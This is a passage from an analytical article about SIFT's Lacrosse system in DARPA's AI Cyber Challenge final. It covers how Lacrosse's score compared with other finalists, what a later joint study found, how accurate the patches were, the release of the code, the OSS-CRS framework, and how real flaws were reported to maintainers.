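Like Lacrosse, 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing for its PoVs, yet it earned 70.37 PoV points. This is the best evidence against blaming Lacrosse's result on fuzzing. According to Zhang and colleagues, about 21 of those points came from Java, almost the same number as Trail of Bits earned from Java with an LLM agent. 42-b3yond-6ug spent only $1,100 on LLMs, so Lacrosse's low LLM spending did not rule out a good PoV score either.

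The comparison is imperfect because 42-b3yond-6ug had more sophisticated fuzzers. The ordinary parallel fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues tested is closer to a minimum standard for Lacrosse. If Lacrosse had found the same 34 planted flaws and received 1.68 points for each, it would have had about 57 points from PoVs. Six correct patches with bundles, at the values Lacrosse actually got, would have added another 54, for a total of 111 before any accuracy penalty, enough for sixth place.

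This estimate is generous, since the researchers ran their fuzzer under better conditions than the contest offered. All the finalists had to work on many tasks at once, and they missed some flaws that the ordinary fuzzer found. Some projects had unusual build procedures that the systems couldn't handle. One flaw in systemd, a collection of programs that manages Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run, so a CRS that tested each input once discarded a valid PoV. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default.

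In one project, Lacrosse's crude check for duplicates might even have helped. Shadowsocks-libev, a tool for getting around internet censorship, contained five very similar buffer overflows in a single function. Some systems compared the crashes and wrongly grouped them as one flaw. Lacrosse would have submitted every distinct input and could have scored for all five.

The systemd task is a good test of whether Lacrosse's fuzzers were the problem. It came in the second phase and contained four planted flaws that *Littoral Bonsai*, AIxCC's description of the task, calls "trivially fuzzable". Five of the seven teams scored with PoVs there. Lacrosse had only one counted PoV in the whole final, so it missed at least three of the four. Its fuzzers were suited to these flaws, and an early crash explains the misses much better than a weakness in its method.

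Lacrosse's method would have held it back even if the system had kept running. Together, the finalists found 22 planted flaws that the ordinary fuzzer could not. Fifteen were in delta scans, where an LLM could read the change and work out what input would exploit the flaw. Others required text that still had a particular form after the program decoded it. Lacrosse would probably have missed many of these flaws, especially in Java, though its LLMs might have spotted a few and patched them without a PoV.

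One of Lacrosse's three counted patches was correct, a worse rate than most rivals achieved, but three patches are far too few for a fair comparison. The correct patch did have to pass a demanding test, since the organizers must have run it against Lacrosse's own 1,200-plus inputs.

### Real-world flaws and awards

Across all seven teams, the final went much better than the semifinal. The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Carney's slides give a total of 70 planted flaws, which made the rates 77% and 61%. After a review, DARPA corrected the total to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which raises the rates to 86% and 68%. Zhang and colleagues also use 63. The corrected announcement describes the 68% as the share of found flaws that were patched, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found.

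Sources also differ on the number of real flaws, meaning those that were in the projects before the organizers changed anything. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. They don't explain the difference. DARPA published its figure with the results, while it was still reporting the flaws to the projects' maintainers, so later analysis may have added some. The count also depends on which crashes are judged to share a cause. Thirteen of the 25 were in two Java projects, PDFBox and POI, and several of those involved the same kind of failure, such as running out of memory.

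According to DARPA, every team found at least one real flaw. Lacrosse received the "Raiders of the Lost PoV" award for this. The fourth-placed team, which calls itself Fuzzing Brain on its website, also lists the award among its own.

Lacrosse's find is hard to reconcile with its score. It scored for one PoV, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a planted flaw, and a PoV for a separate real flaw should have counted as a second. The organizers may have first treated the two flaws as one and separated them later. The flaw behind Lacrosse's points may instead have been the real one, but its only scoring patch was for C code, and DARPA counted no patches for real flaws in C.

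Its other award, "Professional Assassin", was for a PoV success rate above 95%. Lacrosse's rate was 100%, based on that one counted PoV, and Team Atlanta also reached 100%, with 43. Lacrosse's award reflects slightly more than one working PoV. Any PoV that failed to reproduce would have counted as wrong, and none did, so every duplicate Lacrosse submitted must also have worked.

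## What Musliner and his colleagues have said, and what became of the system

### The interview and the DEF CON talk

Musliner, Pelican and McLure discussed Lacrosse in their 89-minute interview with CTF Radiooo, which came out on July 17, 2025, three weeks before the results were announced. If the scored round kept to DARPA's schedule, it had ended about two weeks before the interview came out.

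The show notes summarize the conversation by topic and don't attribute opinions to individual speakers. The topics include SIFT's earlier competitions, communication between agents, the role of LLMs, strategies for submitting patches, and the implications of releasing the code. The notes don't give the team's position on most of these. At the end of the interview, according to the notes, the team emphasized effective collaboration and saw potential in combining symbolic reasoning with LLMs.

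Symbolic reasoning uses explicit facts and rules, in steps a person can check. In the clinic example, a symbolic tool could treat the record's first byte as an unknown number n and determine from the code that the copy overflows whenever n is above 16. Examining every path through a large program this way takes far too long, so an LLM could help by pointing the tool to the right function.

SIFT's guide already describes Lacrosse as combining fuzzing with symbolic reasoning. "Symbolic reasoning" probably refers to the Lisp code that coordinates the agents, because Zhang and colleagues list no tool in Lacrosse that solves for inputs as in the clinic example. They credit only one finalist, Team Atlanta, with such a tool.

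Musliner and McLure spoke at DEF CON in a 40-minute slot on the afternoon of Saturday, August 9, the day after DARPA announced the results. The stage program (AIxCC, 2025) lists their talk as "Testing 1, 2, 3 Testing", with a subtitle about finding and repairing flaws automatically, quickly and in large numbers. All seven finalists had slots that weekend, and DARPA later described their talks collectively as covering challenges and lessons learned.

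The program has no abstract for the talk. The talk's title suggests that testing was a main theme, which would suit a system built around fuzzers, but doesn't show whether the speakers discussed the crash. DEF CON put a video on its YouTube channel, and Handelman linked to it in *DEF CON 33* without summarizing it.

### The joint study

Musliner and Pelican wrote Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study with 21 co-authors, 11 of them at Georgia Tech and six at Kudu Dynamics. At least two authors checked each technical analysis, and the teams reviewed the passages about them before submission. The conclusions are the group's, so none can be identified from the paper as Musliner's own. The group presented the study at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference, where it was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award, according to Georgia Tech (2026).

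The authors concluded that the finalists' main problem was getting good techniques to work together reliably. They thought a CRS that reliably applied ordinary fuzzing and simple patching agents would have ranked among the top three. The two patching agents they tested fixed 31 and 33 of the 63 planted flaws. Between them, the agents fixed nine flaws that no finalist fixed.

In one of these cases, Team Atlanta's system contained the agent that succeeded in the researchers' test. But the system allowed only 30 minutes per flaw so that it could handle dozens of tasks at once, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

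The top-three estimate is optimistic because the researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw. A contest system has to identify the relevant harnesses itself, and most finalists failed to do this dependably for six days. The evidence that stability mattered is stronger, because Team Atlanta built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working.

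Carney made a related point in DARPA's podcast of September 22, 2025. He said the scoreboard accurately reflected how the teams had performed in the contest but was "not an accurate representation of their potential or even capability today". He was talking about all the finalists, and as the program's manager he had an interest in presenting them well. Still, 42-b3yond-6ug, whose submission code was faulty, is a clear example. Lacrosse is harder to judge because its early crash makes its low score a poor measure of its ability and also left very few results from which to estimate what it could have done.

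The study's second lesson is that a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. One of the test agents' patches for an image library stopped the crash but produced incorrect colors at the edges of pictures. Others stopped infinite loops by arbitrarily limiting the number of repetitions. A similar patch for the clinic would silently cut every name to 16 letters. The crash would disappear, and tests with only short names would pass, but some patients' records would be wrong.

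In the final, 83.8% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79.2% of Trail of Bits' were correct, compared with 31.7% of Theori's and 23.3% of Fuzzing Brain's. The two low rates came mainly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Shellphish reached 100%, which the authors attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to the tasks it happened to patch. The more accurate systems tested patches against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched program or had an LLM look for mistakes. Lacrosse used a single PoV and did no fuzzing afterwards, so it had less protection against incorrect patches.

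Later work by Team Atlanta's researchers suggests the same. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reported that they reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing all automated checks. Choosing among patches from several systems worked at least as well as relying on the best single system.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the finalists had budgets of hundreds of dollars per task and ran on clusters of rented computers. A volunteer who maintains a small project needs a cheap system that runs on one machine. The researchers suggest that future contests include a track with tight resource limits and involve open-source maintainers in planning how they will use the systems afterwards.

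They also want better logs. Teams uploaded only selected events, often out of order, so the authors usually couldn't tell why a system had missed a particular flaw. More complete logs might have shown what filled the memory of Lacrosse's scheduler.

### The released code

Carney's slides gave August 24, 2025, as the release date for Lacrosse's and 42-b3yond-6ug's code. Four other finalists had released theirs by the time he presented the results, and Fuzzing Brain's was due on August 10. All seven systems were out according to DARPA's September podcast, so SIFT was at most about four weeks late.

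The released system is hard to run outside the contest. To follow SIFT's guide, users must log in to the contest's own Azure domain, enter addresses and passwords for the competition server, and start three very large cloud machines. DARPA has also released the server software, so users could recreate the contest setup themselves, but that is a lot of work for someone who only wants to check a project for flaws.

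In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues examined all seven released systems and found that, more than half a year after the contest, they were largely unusable outside their original teams. Every team had built its own versions of the same basic services, such as tracking LLM spending, and had designed its system for a cloud environment that DARPA has since shut down. None of the systems offered a clean way to take out one component and combine it with another team's.

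By March 2026, Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain had standalone versions that could run on a single machine, and Shellphish had published instructions for local use. Lacrosse had neither, nor did the systems of Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug. Chin and his colleagues were promoting their own solution to these problems, but SIFT's guide supports what they wrote about Lacrosse. Lacrosse should be easier to adapt in one respect than the winning system, which needed more than 20 cloud machines.

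In *OSS-CRS*, a slide presentation for an open-source security event, Chin (2026) called the finalists' code "largely unmaintained". He counted two archived projects, three with no activity and two still active.

Team Atlanta, a former rival, made a GitHub repository called lacrosse-seed-gen, which it describes as containing only the Lacrosse component that has an LLM write starting inputs for the fuzzers. The repository still includes SIFT's guide to the full system and has no published releases, so it shows Team Atlanta's interest in SIFT's work but not how well the component performs on its own.

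### OSS-CRS

Team Atlanta probably separated this component for use with OSS-CRS, the framework that Chin and his colleagues built to make the finalists' techniques reusable. OSS-CRS runs other people's systems, or parts of them, on any project in the OSS-Fuzz format, which more than 1,000 open-source projects use.

A user writes one configuration file that names the systems to run and limits their processors, memory and LLM spending. OSS-CRS prepares the systems, builds the project under test, and then starts the search. The systems exchange results through a shared folder. One team's fuzzer could put the clinic's 41-byte record there, and another team's patching agent could pick it up and write the missing length check.

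Each system has its own memory limit, so one that runs out of memory doesn't bring down the others. This would contain a failure like Lacrosse's, though it wouldn't help a system whose own scheduler had crashed. The framework's first method for removing duplicates is comparing hashes, which Lacrosse also did. Chin and colleagues describe comparing crash details as a possible extension.

To test the framework, they adapted three of the bug-finding parts of Team Atlanta's system, which took roughly one to four days' work each. They ran the result on eight projects, using a single machine with 32 processor cores and up to $50 of LLM use per run. It found 10 previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. When the paper came out, maintainers had fixed three of the 10, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded about the other six. The test shows that at least one finalist's methods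 can work without the contest's cloud, but the researchers had not yet adapted any of the other six systems.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, adopted OSS-CRS as a project in April 2026. OpenSSF's *CRS Registry* includes components based on the systems of Theori, Trail of Bits and 42-b3yond-6ug, though some are still only planned. Part of Lacrosse could also be reused as a component, even if nobody runs the whole system again.

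### Real flaws and deployment prizes

The finalists also had to deal with the real flaws their systems had found during the contest. Open-source maintainers were already struggling with unreliable AI-written reports. Chin and colleagues report that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool and one of the projects in the final, stopped offering rewards for reported bugs after such submissions overwhelmed them.

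OpenSSF therefore brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that organizes security work for open-source projects. OSTIF chose the security company Ada Logics to check each finding before anyone contacted a maintainer. Woeste reported for OSTIF in *Hack to the Future* that Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues. In several cases, the maintainers received a CRS-written patch with the report.

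Not all 27 were security problems that still needed fixing. Some projects had already changed the code. One issue had already turned up in OSS-Fuzz, and others fell outside what a project regards as a security flaw. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any type of exception (a kind of program error) when it processes a document, so a file that only causes an exception is not a vulnerability by its standards. Woeste suggests that future systems read a project's documentation and filter out such findings themselves.

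Her total is slightly higher than the 25 distinct real flaws that Zhang and colleagues counted. She doesn't explain the difference, but she counts issues that Ada Logics could reproduce, and two of these may share a cause. Zhang and colleagues place only 10 of their 25 flaws in the six affected projects she names. Most of the other 15 were in PDFBox and POI, so her list may cover only projects with findings that OSTIF considered worth pursuing.

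Woeste names Lacrosse among the seven teams that worked with OSTIF and Kudu Dynamics to make the reports accurate. SIFT's system had found at least one real flaw, but Woeste doesn't credit individual findings to teams, and the 27 issues are a joint result of all the finalists.

In the September podcast, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, described a further $1.4 million in prizes for teams that used their systems on critical infrastructure software after the contest. Each team could earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000. All seven finalists had the same terms, so SIFT could in principle have earned as much as Team Atlanta. The rewards were still available in February 2026, when Jeff Diecks, who leads OpenSSF's work on AIxCC, discussed them in the OpenSSF podcast episode *Cyber Reasoning Systems* (2026).

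Woeste gives later results for three teams:

- Fuzzing Brain found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36.
- Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed.
- 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and 10 in other software.

She reports no such finds by Lacrosse, and SIFT doesn't appear to have announced any deployment prize.
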